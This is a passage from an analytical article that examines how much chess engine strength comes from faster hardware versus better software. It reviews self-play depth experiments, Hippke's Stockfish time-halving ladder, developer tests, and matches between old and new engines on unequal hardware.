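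### Problems with the data

Positions per second is an inconsistent measure of computing power because machines do different amounts of work on each position. A single chip designed for Deep Blue searched 3 to 5 million positions a second, about as many as the entire Deep Thought 2 machine, but with a much more elaborate evaluation function. Hsu and colleagues estimated that a general-purpose computer would need 2,000 to 3,000 instructions to do the chip's work on one position.

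The measure also counts some software improvement as hardware. A programmer who makes an engine's code twice as fast doubles the number of positions it searches per second on the same computer, and the regression counts that as twice the computing power. Design changes also sped up ChipTest, Deep Thought's predecessor. In 1986, with Hsu's move-generating chip attached to an existing chess program, it searched 50,000 positions a second. A year later, after the team had built a search engine around the chip and completed its low-level code, it searched 400,000 to 500,000. On the regression line, that difference corresponds to about 230 rating points.

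The ratings also have a break at 2006, where Thompson and colleagues join the human and computer rating pools, so the later ratings depend on games between engines. If a point on an engine list is worth less than a point on the human scale, as some forum participants suspect, the join makes the line too steep at its upper end. The earlier ratings are on the human scale but rest on few games. Regan counts a few hundred notable games between humans and computers under tournament conditions in 40 years, and at most a dozen for any major version of a machine. Random errors in the ratings add scatter without biasing the slope, unlike random errors in the speeds, which flatten it.

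The fastest machines are also closely related. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, says that ChipTest, Deep Thought and Deep Thought II, all based on Hsu's move generator, were among the top chess programs for about ten years, until Deep Blue surpassed them. If that design was unusually strong or weak for its speed, several points at the fast end lie on the same side of the line. The standard error of 16 is too small if it was calculated as though these points were independent.

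The obvious remedy is to add the date to the regression, but no published reanalysis appears to have done so. In June 2026, Thompson's lab still listed the work only as a June 2022 paper, with no journal version. Adding the date might not settle much, because it is so closely correlated with computing power. If the r² between them is 0.9, including both would roughly triple the standard error of b, from 16 to about 50, which would make a b of 150 hard to distinguish from one of 240.

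The most useful observations for such a regression are machines far from the trend, such as a slow computer running a newer program. Regan estimated ratings from the quality of players' moves, so players can be compared even if they had no opponents in common. Deep Blue's estimated rating in its 1997 match was 2850 ± 190. Pocket Fritz, running on a mobile phone in 2009, had an estimated rating of 2905 ± 165, although the phone could search only a tiny fraction of Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second.

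## Giving the same engine more or less time

In the regression of ratings on speed, the programs changed along with the machines. Matches between two copies of one engine avoid this problem. One copy gets an extra ply of depth, or twice the time, so any lasting difference in the results comes from the extra computing.

### Belle and its successors

Ken Thompson pioneered the method with Belle, a special-purpose machine that was then the world computer chess champion. Grace, citing a 1991 book by Levy and Newborn, reports that Belle gained about 200 points for each extra ply between ratings of 1400 and 2000, and less above that. If each extra ply requires six times the speed, a gain of 200 points per ply is about 77 points per doubling of speed.

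Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, listed the published experiments of this kind:

| Program | Year | Games per match | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belle | 1982 | 20 | 246 per ply |
| Belle | 1983 | 20 | 217 per ply |
| TechMate | 1988 | 32 or more | 156 per doubling of time |
| Hitech | 1990 | 16 | 195 per ply |
| Lotech, Hitech with less chess knowledge | 1990 | 16 | 232 per ply |
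| Zugzwang | 1994 | 50 | 109 per doubling of speed |
| Phoenix | 1996 | 20 | 228 per ply |
| The Turk | 1997 | 80 | about 200 per ply |

These matches hardly showed the shrinking gains that nearly everyone expected as searches went deeper. Belle's 100 games in 1982 showed no slowdown up to eight plies, and its 300 games in 1983 showed only a hint of one from six plies on. In The Turk's matches, the deeper side's score rose from six plies on. Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997) reported in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* that the side searching one ply deeper usually scored about 80%, whatever the depth, while in Othello and checkers each further ply helped less. They argued that chess had diminishing returns too, but that the programs' frequent errors and the unusual length of self-play games hid them.

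Heinz was not convinced, and thought the matches were simply too short to show anything. If a side scores a fraction w of the points in n games, the standard error of its score is

√(w(1 − w) / n)

A score of 75% in 20 games corresponds to a lead of 191 Elo points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 94%, or from about 40 to 480 points, so twenty games are too few to distinguish a gain of 100 points from one of 300. Heinz estimated that testing for diminishing returns takes at least 1,000 games per match.

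### Fritz 6 from 5 to 12 plies

Heinz then ran matches of that size with Fritz 6, a commercial program that anyone could buy to repeat the test. The depth limit applied only to the main search, so Fritz could still extend some lines and cut others short, as it does in normal play. Both sides had the same opening book and memory, and they played each opening twice with colours reversed.

*Self-Play* (Haworth, 2003) gives the final results, with 3,000 games in each match. The last column here is the number of games the deeper side won for each one it lost.

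| Depths | Wins | Draws | Losses | Elo gain | Wins per loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 | 4.2 |
| 7 against 6 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 | 5.6 |
| 8 against 7 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 | 4.4 |
| 9 against 8 | 47.8% | 41.2% | 11.1% | 134 | 4.3 |
| 10 against 9 | 41.7% | 48.4% | 9.9% | 115 | 4.2 |
| 11 against 10 | 37.5% | 50.8% | 11.7% | 92 | 3.2 |
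| 12 against 11 | 35.3% | 53.1% | 11.6% | 84 | 3.0 |

The value of an extra ply fell by about half. Heinz's analysis treated every draw as half a win and half a loss, which overstates the role of chance. Haworth counted draws as a separate result, which lowers the variance of a game's score from s(1 − s) to s(1 − s) − d/4, where s is the expected score and d is the share of draws. On that basis, Haworth was at least 99.9% confident that the gains shrink with depth in both the even-depth and odd-depth series. The small rise between the first two matches remains unexplained, and Haworth wondered whether returns might increase at very shallow depths.

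At greater depths, the deeper side drew games that it would previously have won, but it did not lose more often. Up to ten plies, it won at least four games for each loss, so the Elo gain fell mostly because draws became more common. Had the ratio of wins to losses stayed at 4.2 while draws rose from 30.5% to 53.1%, the gain would have fallen from 159 points to 104. It fell to 84, so draws account for roughly three-quarters of the decline and a lower ratio of wins to losses for the rest.

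### New best moves at greater depths

In 1985, Newborn proposed a test that takes much less computing time than playing matches. An engine searches a set of positions one ply deeper at a time, and the experimenter counts how often the extra ply changes the engine's choice of move. Newborn assumed that a move chosen after a deeper search is usually better. Belle searched 447 positions from real games to 11 plies, and Heinz notes that the results correlated closely with those of Ken Thompson's matches. Grace reports that Newborn, too, found the gains slowing at greater depths, but she doesn't say how quickly.

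In "Crafty Goes Deep" (1997), Robert Hyatt and Newborn repeated the test with Hyatt's program Crafty, searching 347 positions to 14 plies. From the 9th ply to the 14th, each new ply still changed Crafty's choice of move in 15% to 17% of positions, with hardly any decline. Heinz (1999) got much the same result with another program, DarkThought. At 11 to 14 plies, the average for both programs was about 16%, although DarkThought's rate dropped to 13.7% at the last ply. In a later run to 16 plies, DarkThought's rate was again about 15%.

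These sets of positions are too small to show a gradual decline. Hyatt and Newborn's set had 343 positions after Heinz removed duplicates (*Experimental Results*). With that many, a rate of 16% is uncertain by about four percentage points either way, so even the drop to 13.7% could be chance. The rate also depends on the engine. *Experimental Results for the Opening Positions* (Heinz, 1999) found that, on the opening positions alone, Crafty still changed its move about 20% of the time at 14 plies and DarkThought only about 13%.

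Larger samples did show that the chance of a new best move declines with depth. A 2005 experiment ran Crafty to 20 plies, and to 18 plies on a set of 4,500 opening positions. The chance fell exponentially with depth, and it fell faster in positions nearer the end of the game. Guid and Bratko ran Crafty, Rybka and Shredder on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games and found that the rate of decline depended on how good the position was for one side and on the quality of the engine's evaluation function.

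How often an engine changes its move is only a proxy for playing strength, because many changes don't matter. When several moves are almost equally good, an engine may switch between them from one ply to the next. In the Crafty and DarkThought data, only 30% to 50% of new best moves were ones the program had not preferred at any earlier depth. If the best move changes in 16% of searches, such a move appears in one search in every 12 to 20. Even then, the new move may be only slightly better, or the game may already be won. Crafty's rate of change stayed almost the same between 9 and 14 plies, while the value of an extra ply to Fritz fell from 134 points to 84 between 9 and 12.

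Neither method gives an engine a rating that applies outside its own matches, since self-play measures only the differences between depths. A 2013 experiment related each search depth to human ratings by using Houdini 1.5a, at a depth of 20 plies, to assess the quality of human play in that year's Candidates Tournament. It too found diminishing returns from deeper search.

### The Stockfish 8 ladder

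Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, covered a much wider range of computing power to estimate how a modern engine would have played on old computers. The engine was Stockfish 8, from 2016, which CCRL rated at 3302 on a 2.4 GHz Athlon with 40 moves in 15 minutes. On that processor Stockfish searched 777,000 positions a second, or 17.5 million a move at an average of 22.5 seconds a move. Hippke's own computer was about ten times faster, so it could do the same work in 90 seconds for 40 moves.

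Stockfish with 90 seconds then played Stockfish with 45 seconds, and the matches continued through twelve halvings of the time. Hippke calculated each level's rating by subtracting the rating gap from the rating of the level above. The lowest level, at 4,300 positions per move, came out at 1903 points.

| Positions a move | Loss at each halving | Average loss | Houdini 3, by formula |
|---|---|---|---|
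| 17.5 million to 1.1 million | 14, 20, 28, 35 | 24 | 82 |
| 1.1 million to 68,000 | 108, 67, 53, 175 | 101 | 124 |
| 68,000 to 4,300 | 86, 277, 201, 335 | 225 | 209 |

The twelve halvings average 117 points, which is far from the average of either the top or the bottom group. Neither this figure nor the 70 points usually quoted on forums works well as a general rule.

The measurements for individual steps are unreliable. The jump from a 53-point loss at one halving to a 175-point loss at the next is more likely to be noise than a feature of the engine. Hippke played only 100 games in the first match and raised the number to 1,000 in the second half of the series. Even if 80% of the games ended in draws, a 100-game match has a margin of error of about 30 points either way, so the true value of the first loss, measured at 14 points, could be zero or 40.

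The last column comes from a rule of thumb for another engine, Houdini 3. Laskos, in *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, fitted the gain from doubling the number of nodes as

gain ≈ 18,100 / (ln N)²

where N is the number of nodes per move. The formula gives about 94 points at a million nodes and 65 at 17.5 million. It may not be accurate at the bottom of the table, and two engines may count nodes differently. Still, the two curves are similar at low speeds and far apart at high ones. By Hippke's account, a doubling was worth less than 70 points to Stockfish 8 from about a million positions a move, and to Houdini 3 only from about four million.

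Hippke concluded that the curve depends on the engine, but the top of the Stockfish ladder is probably too flat. In an older test, Stockfish's developers gave one copy of the engine 60 seconds a game plus 0.6 seconds a move, and the other eight times as much. The copy with more time won 561 games, drew 434 and lost 5, a lead of 218 points with a margin of error of 16. At a million positions a second and 40 moves a game, the extra time raises the number of positions searched per move from about 2 million to 17 million. On Hippke's ladder, the same increase is worth 62 points.

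The versions of Stockfish differed, but the openings may explain more of the gap. Hippke's sample command for running the matches does not include a file of openings. If every game began from the normal starting position, many would have ended in draws, and the gaps at the top would be too small. At the bottom, the gaps are probably too large, because the 1903 figure comes from adding twelve self-play results, and self-play tends to exaggerate differences.

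Reducing an engine's time also doesn't fully reproduce the effect of an older computer, which had less memory as well as a slower processor. Engines store positions they have already searched in a hash table to avoid searching them again. Stockfish's developers found that cutting this table from 64 megabytes to 1 lowered Stockfish 15.1's rating by about 48 points in games of 60 seconds a side, and by about 94 with four times as much time. A test that gives an engine more time but keeps the same small hash table will therefore underestimate how much a better computer helps.

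### What small speed-ups are worth

Stockfish's developers need to know whether making the code 1% faster is worth the trouble. From tests at two time controls, they derived a formula for speed-ups of up to about 5%, where x is the percentage increase in speed:

| Time for each side | Elo gain |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds plus 0.1 a move | 2.10x |
| 60 seconds plus 0.6 a move | 1.43x |

A 16% speed-up, the largest tested, gained 32 points in the shorter games and 21 in the longer ones. Doubling an engine's speed equals about 70 successive speed-ups of 1%. If each added as much as the first, a doubling would be worth about 145 points at 10 seconds and 100 at 60, but the later ones add less. An eightfold increase in time from 60 seconds gained an average of 73 points per doubling. A chain of two matches implies that an eightfold increase from 10 seconds gains about 393 points, or 131 per doubling.

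Newer versions of Stockfish gain less from extra time. In a tournament with games of 5 seconds a side, the developers entered each of versions 7 to 15 twice, once with normal time and once with 20% more. With one set of openings, the extra time added 38 to 41 points for versions 7 to 11 but only 25 for version 15, a drop from about 145 points per doubling of time to 93. Stockfish 12, the first version to use a neural network, still gained 38 points, so the drop did not come immediately with the network.

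Ratings from March 2026 fit this pattern. On the Computer Chess Index, Stockfish 18 led Stockfish 11, the last version without a neural network, by 395 points at the short time control, 244 at the long one and 225 at the very long one. Ratings at different time controls have no common zero point, but the gaps between engines can be compared. Moving from the short to the long time control helped the older engine by 151 points more than the newer one.

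That same month, Blass went further in the thread *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, writing that doubling an engine's speed had once been worth about 70 points but now gained the top engines almost nothing. Syzygy disputed this, pointing out that doubling the speed is equivalent to doubling the thinking time.

### Draws and unbalanced openings

Draws shrink the Elo gaps in these matches, as they do on the rating lists. According to Stockfish's FAQ, top engines of similar strength now draw nearly all their games against each other from balanced openings, especially when they have plenty of time. Unbalanced openings produce fewer draws. On Stockfish's scale, a one-pawn advantage means a 50% chance of winning against an equal opponent, so a small mistake by either side from such a position can easily change the result.

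Stockfish's developers have tested both kinds of opening in matches between Stockfish 14, from 2021, and Stockfish 17, from 2024. Stockfish 17 always had the same amount of time, while Stockfish 14 had between one and eight times as much. Each match had 35,840 pairs of games, and the engines switched colours within each pair to play the same opening from both sides. The improvement in Stockfish 14's results shows how much the extra time helped it.

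The developers also calculated a measure that ignores pairs in which the engines scored equally. It rises by 100 points for each tenfold increase in the ratio of pairs won to pairs lost, counting a pair double if one engine won both games. These points can be compared only with each other, not with Elo points.

| Starting time | Openings | Elo gain from eight times the time | Gain on the pair measure |
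|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Unbalanced | 183 | 202 |
| 10 seconds | Balanced | 123 | 193 |
| 60 seconds | Unbalanced | 118 | 171 |
| 60 seconds | Balanced | 64 | 157 |

With unbalanced openings, the Elo gain from eight times as much time is 36% smaller in the long games than in the short ones. With balanced openings, it is 48% smaller. On the pair measure, the gain shrinks by only 15% and 19%, so more than half of the apparent decline comes from level results, but some of it is real. Laskos also found that when both copies of Houdini 3 had more time, the stronger side's ratio of wins to losses fell, which more draws alone would not cause.

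The openings also greatly affect the Elo figures. At 60 seconds, the same extra time adds nearly twice as many points from unbalanced openings as from balanced ones. When Stockfish 14 had eight times as much time, 92% of game pairs from balanced openings ended level, compared with 49% from unbalanced ones.

Blass's claim is roughly right for long games from balanced openings. Giving Stockfish 14 eight times its opponent's 60 seconds, instead of six times, added 4 points, or about 11 per doubling. The same increase added 17 points in games from unbalanced openings, or about 40 per doubling.

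However, longer games do not always narrow rating gaps. In matches of 40,000 games, Stockfish 8 led Stockfish 7 by 96 points at 10 seconds and 100 at 60 seconds. Over the same change in time, Stockfish 9's lead over Stockfish 8 grew from 58 to 69, while Stockfish 10's lead over Stockfish 9 fell from 71 to 66. All three leads would have shrunk if the effect of draws always outweighed the other effects of longer games.

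### Perfect play and tuning

Returns may also diminish because engines are approaching perfect play. An engine that always made the best move could not improve with more time. In *Doubling of time control*, a discussion of the engine Komodo, Laskos extrapolated test results to a CCRL rating of 3700 to 3800, where doubling the time would gain nothing and every self-play game would be a draw. Laskos later withdrew some of the general claims about how ratings, draws and gains are related.

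Unbalanced openings can show how close engines are to this limit. With perfect play, every chess position is either a win for one side or a draw, so two perfect players who swapped colours would share the points in every pair of games, however lopsided the opening. Stockfish 17 and Stockfish 14, with 60 seconds each, scored equally in only 15% of pairs from unbalanced openings, compared with 62% from balanced ones. Strong engines therefore still make many mistakes that change results, at least in fast games, but from a balanced opening they usually have enough margin to avoid losing.

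Fritz 6 already showed diminishing returns at 9 to 12 plies, when nearly half its games against itself still had a winner, so nearness to perfection does not explain the earlier results either. One participant in Laskos's Houdini discussion argued that doubling the effort changes a shallow search more than a deep one, which may be enough to explain the results at that level. An extra ply makes a five-ply search a fifth deeper, but a 20-ply search only a twentieth deeper.

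Programmers may also shape part of the curve by tuning engines for particular speeds. In the discussion under Hippke's ladder, one reader asked whether Stockfish's returns diminished so early because its developers had optimised it for small amounts of computing. Hippke replied that the best-known competitions use games of 3 to 90 minutes, which reward good play at many millions of positions a move. But developers need thousands of games to test each change, so they mostly use very fast ones, at a few million positions a move. He thought nobody optimised for anything slower.

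If that is right, Stockfish 8 plays worse at the lowest speeds than a program written for them would, and its steep losses there are partly due to a lack of tuning. Retuning the engine at each speed and measuring the curve again would test this, but neither Hippke nor Laskos did so. The design of the search also matters. One developer kept a neural network fixed and used Monte Carlo tree search, increasing the number of simulations from 800 to 12,800. The rating rose from 2734 to 2967, a steady gain of about 55 points per doubling, with no sign of levelling off.

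This makes it hard to choose a value for b, the gain from ten times the computing power, in the regression. The 11 points per doubling for Stockfish 14 in long games from balanced openings would make b about 36. The average of 225 points per doubling at the bottom of Hippke's ladder would make it about 750, three times the slope that Thompson and colleagues measured for hardware and software together.

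## Matches between old and new engines on unequal hardware

A tester can measure the compute-equivalent gain directly by matching an old engine against a new one and giving the old engine more computing until the two score equally. This avoids converting Elo points into computing power, which is unreliable because the value of extra computing varies too much between engines and speeds.

### Christiano's two matches

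In 2021 Christiano proposed, in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, that someone play such a match at the speeds of two different eras:

| Match | Fixed side | Side the tester adjusts | What the ratio measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old speeds | Old engine on a computer of its time | New engine, slowed down | Improvement that would have helped at the time |
| New speeds | New engine on a modern computer | Old engine, sped up | The same improvement plus adaptation |

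The ratios can differ because programmers tune engines for particular speeds. At modern speeds, an old engine runs far outside the range its programmers had in mind and may waste much of the extra computing power. A new engine has the reverse problem at old speeds. Christiano pointed out that the old-speed ratio understates progress if people have stopped working on software for small computers. He would therefore let the tester use whichever modern engine plays best on such machines, even if it isn't the current champion. He thought most ordinary estimates of software progress fall between the two ratios.

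Christiano suggested using the version of Fritz that won the 1995 world computer championship as the old engine, and the version of Stockfish that had recently won TCEC, the main engine tournament, as the new one. He asked that both engines, when run at old speeds, have only as much memory as the old machine. He also asked the tester to leave out opening books, endgame tables (files of solved positions with few pieces) and learned evaluation if producing them took more computing than the old programmers had available. Otherwise the tester would credit human ingenuity with gains that came from large computers. Christiano also wanted a third engine as a check, since one engine may do unusually well or badly against another.

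Christiano offered at least $1,000 for any plausible version of the experiment and $10,000 for a clean and convincing one. A commenter, Gwern, pointed out that Hippke had already done something close to the half that used old hardware speeds. Christiano replied that he would probably pay Hippke $1,000 for it, and that the full prize was still open to anyone who added the other half, published the data and controlled for memory and endgame tables. The two then sketched a comparison of a 1997 engine and a 2021 engine, each on a 1997 PC and a 2021 PC. No published test appears to have covered all four combinations.

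### A modern engine at 1990s speeds

The title of Hippke's earlier work, *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), refers to the idea that better software could get much stronger performance from existing computers. Hippke asked how slow a computer could be with Stockfish 8 still playing at Kasparov's level, which he put at 2850 points.

Hippke played about 10,000 games, all on a modern machine, matching Stockfish against slower copies of itself and some older engines. To imitate slower hardware, he limited the number of positions Stockfish could search but left its memory unchanged. He then used old benchmarks to convert these limits into millions of instructions per second (MIPS). Stockfish's rating fell to 2850 at 68 MIPS. A 100 MHz 486, on sale in 1994, runs at about 70 MIPS. Hippke concluded that with modern software an ordinary desktop computer could have beaten Kasparov three years before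 Deep Blue, which used 30 general-purpose processors and 480 chess chips.

Instructions per second are a loose guide to how fast a particular program runs. For *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke instead collected speeds that people had measured for Stockfish 8 on real processors. This moved the estimated date at which Stockfish 8 could have played at Kasparov's level from 1994 to 1997. The PC engines of the day reached that level around 2006, so Stockfish 8's lead was about 10 years. Hippke described the earlier chart as showing a lead of about 15 years, although the text of the 2020 post said slightly more than 10.

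The new date is hard to square with Hippke's own measurements. On the ladder of ratings he built by repeatedly halving Stockfish 8's time, 2850 points correspond to about 83,000 positions a move. Multiplying each processor's speed by the time for a move, and reading the rating off the ladder, gives:

| Processor | Year | Positions a second | Rating at 1 second a move | At 22.5 seconds | At 3 minutes |
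|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 386, 33 MHz | 1989 | 1,000 | below the ladder | 2550 | 3000 |
| Pentium, 75 MHz | 1995 | 6,200 | 2080 | 2980 | 3210 |
| Pentium III, 500 MHz | 1999 | 127,000 | 2960 | 3250 | over 3300 |

Stockfish needs hardware from about 1997 to reach a rating of 2850 if it gets only one second a move. Hippke's chart seems to have equated positions per move with positions per second, which amounts to assuming that time limit. At 22.5 seconds a move, the average in the CCRL games that anchor the rating ladder, hardware from the early 1990s is enough. At three minutes a move, as in a tournament game, even the 386 is fast enough, which would make the lead at least 17 years.

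That longer lead is no more reliable than the rating ladder, whose lower ratings come from adding up noisy self-play results. CCRL ratings are also not equivalent to human ratings, and a 386 had far less memory than Hippke's computer. In the other direction, Hippke noted that running Stockfish unchanged on an old processor wastes some of the processor's speed, perhaps a factor of a few, which a programmer could recover by adapting the engine.

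Hippke also tried Leela, which uses a neural network, unlike Stockfish 8. He estimated that Leela would reach 3000 points on a 200 MHz Pentium, and that Stockfish 8 needed about half as much computing to reach the same level. Leela lost more strength than Stockfish as he slowed both down, and its network might not run at all on some old machines. Christiano wanted to measure this kind of adaptation.

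### Tests on old computers

The 2016 forum thread *What's the speed of a recent SF on a 80486-33 MHz ?* (Paloma, syzygy and others) describes several attempts by hobbyists to get closer to the real machines. One participant ran Stockfish 6's speed benchmark on a 150 MHz chip that he considered close to a 50 MHz 486 for chess. Another slowed Stockfish 7 to 6,000 positions a second by switching off the cache of an old Pentium II. At 30 seconds a move, it still won every game against the Android version of Genius, a program with roots in the early 1990s. He guessed its rating at 2500 to 2600 but didn't report how many games he had played.

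A third participant changed Stockfish's code to give it 1/2,400 of its normal thinking time, to imitate a 33 MHz 486. Stockfish beat Zappa 1.1, which CCRL rated at 2604, with 21 wins, 13 draws and 6 losses, a lead of 118 ± 90 rating points. The real handicap may have been much smaller, because in games he played the same day at a harsher setting, Stockfish's clock still showed about a tenth of a second for most moves.

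None of these tests ran Stockfish on an actual 486. Doing so would have required an operating system and libraries that all worked on the old processor, and one participant said such a machine could hold at most 32 megabytes of memory. Jesse Gersenson offered a ThinkPad laptop with a 75 MHz 486 and 12 megabytes of memory, but he needed someone to compile Stockfish for it.

Newer versions are harder to run on old PCs because their neural network needs more memory than most of those machines had. In *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !*, Zenmastur and Lejeune (2020) discussed Stockfish 12, whose network takes about 20 megabytes. A typical 486 had 4 to 8 megabytes, though Zenmastur recalled a 1994 workstation that could easily have had 64. Lejeune estimated that Stockfish 11, which has no network, would search 6,000 positions a second on a 75 MHz Pentium and play at 2900 to 2950. The speed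 agrees with Hippke's measurement, and the rating is close to the ladder's figure for 22.5 seconds a move.

Estimates of the slowest hardware on which an engine could match a grandmaster differ much more. In *what is the oldest hardware when engines at GM level?* (Kaufman and Picado, 2020), one participant thought Stockfish needed 80,000 to 150,000 positions a second, while another thought 3,000 would be enough. Larry Kaufman, who worked on the engine Komodo, estimated that it could match Carlsen in rapid chess with 1/300 of Carlsen's time. All three extrapolated from tests between engines. Stockfish's developers say that version 18 is stronger than any human even on low-end hardware.

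In *The future of computer chess* (Matovic and syzygy, 2025), Thorsten Czub proposed a harder test, arguing that if software had really improved, a modern programmer should be able to beat the Mephisto Nigel Short on the same hardware. This dedicated chess computer from the early 1990s had a 5 MHz 8-bit processor and 8 kilobytes of working memory, and SSDF rated it at 1950. Stockfish can't run on such a machine. Syzygy answered that simply tuning all the settings of the best program of the time would improve it, but programmers then lacked the computing power to do so. Nobody in the discussion had written a modern program for the machine, but according to Matovic, two experienced participants guessed that modern techniques would add about 200 points.

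### Old engines on modern computers

The other half of Christiano's experiment also has practical problems. For *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke first wanted to use Fritz from 1997, but versions before 2001 couldn't communicate with the software that runs automatic matches. He chose Rebel 6 instead. Its author, Ed Schröder, had adapted it to the modern interface, and Rebel had been among the strongest engines from 1980 to 2005.

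Rebel played 1,000 games against Stockfish overnight and lost them all. This result sets a lower bound on the rating gap but no upper bound. If Rebel drew an average of three games in 1,000, it would have about a 5% chance of drawing none. Three draws in 1,000 games are a score of 0.15%, so by the Elo formula the gap is probably at least 1,130 points.

On SSDF's list, Stockfish 13 was 1,129 points ahead of Rebel 6, but Rebel's rating came from a 90 MHz Pentium. Running Rebel on a modern computer should have narrowed the gap and produced more than three draws. Either the extra speed did little for Rebel against such a strong opponent, or the Elo formula is unreliable for such large rating differences. Hippke estimated that ten draws would take 15 days of computing, and he didn't continue.

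Sargon, a program for 8-bit home computers, provides more direct evidence that a very old engine can make poor use of a fast computer. Matovic described a conversion of Sargon that ran about 6,000 times faster on a modern PC but searched only about three plies deeper. Each extra ply therefore multiplied the work by about 18, the cube root of 6,000. A modern engine, with a branching factor below 2, would gain more than 12 plies from the same speed-up.

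### Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13

Hippke got usable results by choosing engines that were closer together, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. For each year he picked a good processor costing less than $1,000. Stockfish searched 10 million positions a second on the 2013 processor, an Intel i7-4770K, and 78 million on the 2021 one, an AMD 5950X, so hardware had become about eight times faster.

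Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computing power to match Stockfish 13, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35 times. With eight times as much, it closed 189 rating points of the gap between them. Hippke divided this by the full gap, measured as 379 points on CCRL's list and 631 in the Stockfish team's self-play tests, and concluded that computing power explained 30% to 50% of the progress.

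The division uses the wrong total, because both published gaps come from games on equal hardware and so measure software alone. Moving from Stockfish 3 on the 2013 processor to Stockfish 13 on the 2021 processor would bring gains from both the better program and the faster chip. If the two gains simply add, the total with CCRL's gap is 379 + 189 = 568 points, and hardware's share is 189/568, or about a third.

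| Software gap | Hardware gain | Total | Hardware share | Hippke's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 379 (CCRL) | 189 | 568 | 33% | 50% |
| 631 (Stockfish team) | 189 | 820 | 23% | 30% |

The computing ratios give another estimate without using Elo points. Eight times the computing is three doublings, and 32 times is five, for a total of eight. Hardware supplied three of them, or 38%.

These ratios also suggest that an Elo gap of 379 points fits the matches better than one of 631. The first three doublings gave Stockfish 3 an average of 63 points each. The next two would have to add 95 each to close a gap of 379 points, or 221 each to close a gap of 631. Extra computing usually adds less at each doubling, so 631 is far too large, and even 379 may be somewhat high. A hardware share of about a third is more plausible than a quarter.

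Adding the gains also assumes that the faster processor helps Stockfish 13 as much as it helped Stockfish 3, which Hippke did not test. Recent versions have gained less from extra time than older ones, which would make hardware's share smaller.

The corrected split is close to the 70% software and 30% hardware that Hippke had predicted in the discussion under Christiano's post. His reasoning contained an error, however. He compared 700 points of software gains over eight years with 375 points from computers that had become 400 times faster. At his own rate of 70 points per doubling of speed, 375 points correspond to a 40-fold speedup, and the processors he later compared differed in speed by only a factor of eight.

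All the games were fast, at 30 seconds or less, and Hippke gives 100 games as the minimum for a useful result without saying how many he played for each figure. His sample command also loads a file named for Stockfish 14, not 13. He used no opening books or endgame tables, as Christiano had asked, and judged that both matter little, with the largest endgame tables worth about 50 points and books less. He thought memory was worth only a few points. Stockfish's own tests, in which a much smaller hash table lowered the rating by 48 to 94 points, suggest that memory can matter more than that, especially in long games.

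### Bigger handicaps

Forum members had argued over such comparisons for years. In *Hardware vs Software*, a debate from around the end of 2008, one side claimed that computers had become 200 times faster in ten years and that this was worth about 600 points. The other side replied that Fritz 5, the leading engine of December 1998, was 622 points behind Rybka on the same modern hardware. By those figures, hardware and software each contributed about half of the progress. But the 622-point gap was measured on the fast computers of 2008, so it included whatever Rybka gained from being better adapted to that hardware. The hardware side also distrusted the old ratings and wanted to settle the question with a match at 200-to-1 odds.

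In 2014 Albert Silver heard two strong players, one of them a grandmaster, claim that ten years of progress in chess engines had come entirely from faster computers. For *Komodo 8* (Silver, 2014), he ran that year's Komodo on a smartphone against Deep Shredder 10, from 2006, on a four-core desktop PC. Komodo took about 50 times longer to search 20 plies on the phone than on the PC. Komodo won four games and drew two in the match.

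This match used two real, unequal computers, which few others have done, but six games are too few to measure the gap. Silver had to enter every move by hand. Readers questioned the factor of 50. One thought modern phones were only 8 to 10 times slower than a desktop, although another measured a factor of 41 between his own devices by comparing the time they took to reach the same search depth. A third objected that a 2006 program might not use a 2014 processor efficiently. The result rules out the claim Silver set out to test, at least for these engines, but it can't show precisely how much of the progress came from hardware and how much from software.

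A much better test, which Roman Zhukov posted in *Stockfish 11 at 120k nodes per move* (Drost, 2020), gave the old engine a larger advantage. It matched Fruit 2.1, one of the best engines of 2005, against a development version of Stockfish from April 29, 2020, a few months before Stockfish adopted a neural network. Both ran on one core of the same Intel i5-760 processor.

| | Stockfish, April 2020 | Fruit 2.1 |
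|---|---|---|
| Time for the game | 8 seconds | 140 minutes |
| Added per move | 0.04 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Hash table | 8 MB | 256 MB |
| Positions searched per move | 187,000 | 274.6 million |
| Wins | 52 | 11 |

The other 37 games were draws, so Stockfish scored 70.5%. That is a lead of 151 Elo points, with a 95% range of about 100 to 210. Fruit had about 1,000 times as much time as Stockfish and searched nearly 1,500 times as many positions per move.

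Stockfish won clearly, so the compute-equivalent gain must be more than 1,000. The exact figure depends on how many points Fruit would gain from each further doubling of its time, which Zhukov didn't measure. To match Stockfish, Fruit would need about 4,500 times as much time if it gained 70 points per doubling, and over 30,000 times as much if it gained 30.

The match resembles the old-speed half of Christiano's experiment. Fruit searched at least as many positions as it could have in a tournament game on a 2005 PC, and Stockfish searched about as many as Hippke's 386 could in three minutes. Most of the factor of 1,000 therefore comes from improvements that would already have helped in 2005. The match conditions were also fairly close to those in which Stockfish is tested. Its developers run many of their tests at 10 seconds a game plus 0.1 seconds a move, which on Zhukov's processor allows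 only about twice as many positions per move as Stockfish searched in the match.

Zhukov reposted the result in October 2025, during the dispute that Czub had started about 8-bit machines. In that dispute, syzygy estimated that a single processor core had become less than ten times faster between 2005 and 2020. If so, software contributed at least a factor of 1,000 to the 10,000-fold improvement in single-core chess. Czub and others objected that many of Stockfish's techniques became possible only with larger memories and faster machines. Syzygy answered that Stockfish without its network would run well on a 2005 PC. Zhukov's match supports this narrower claim, since Stockfish had only 8 megabytes for its hash table.

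### How the ratio changes with speed

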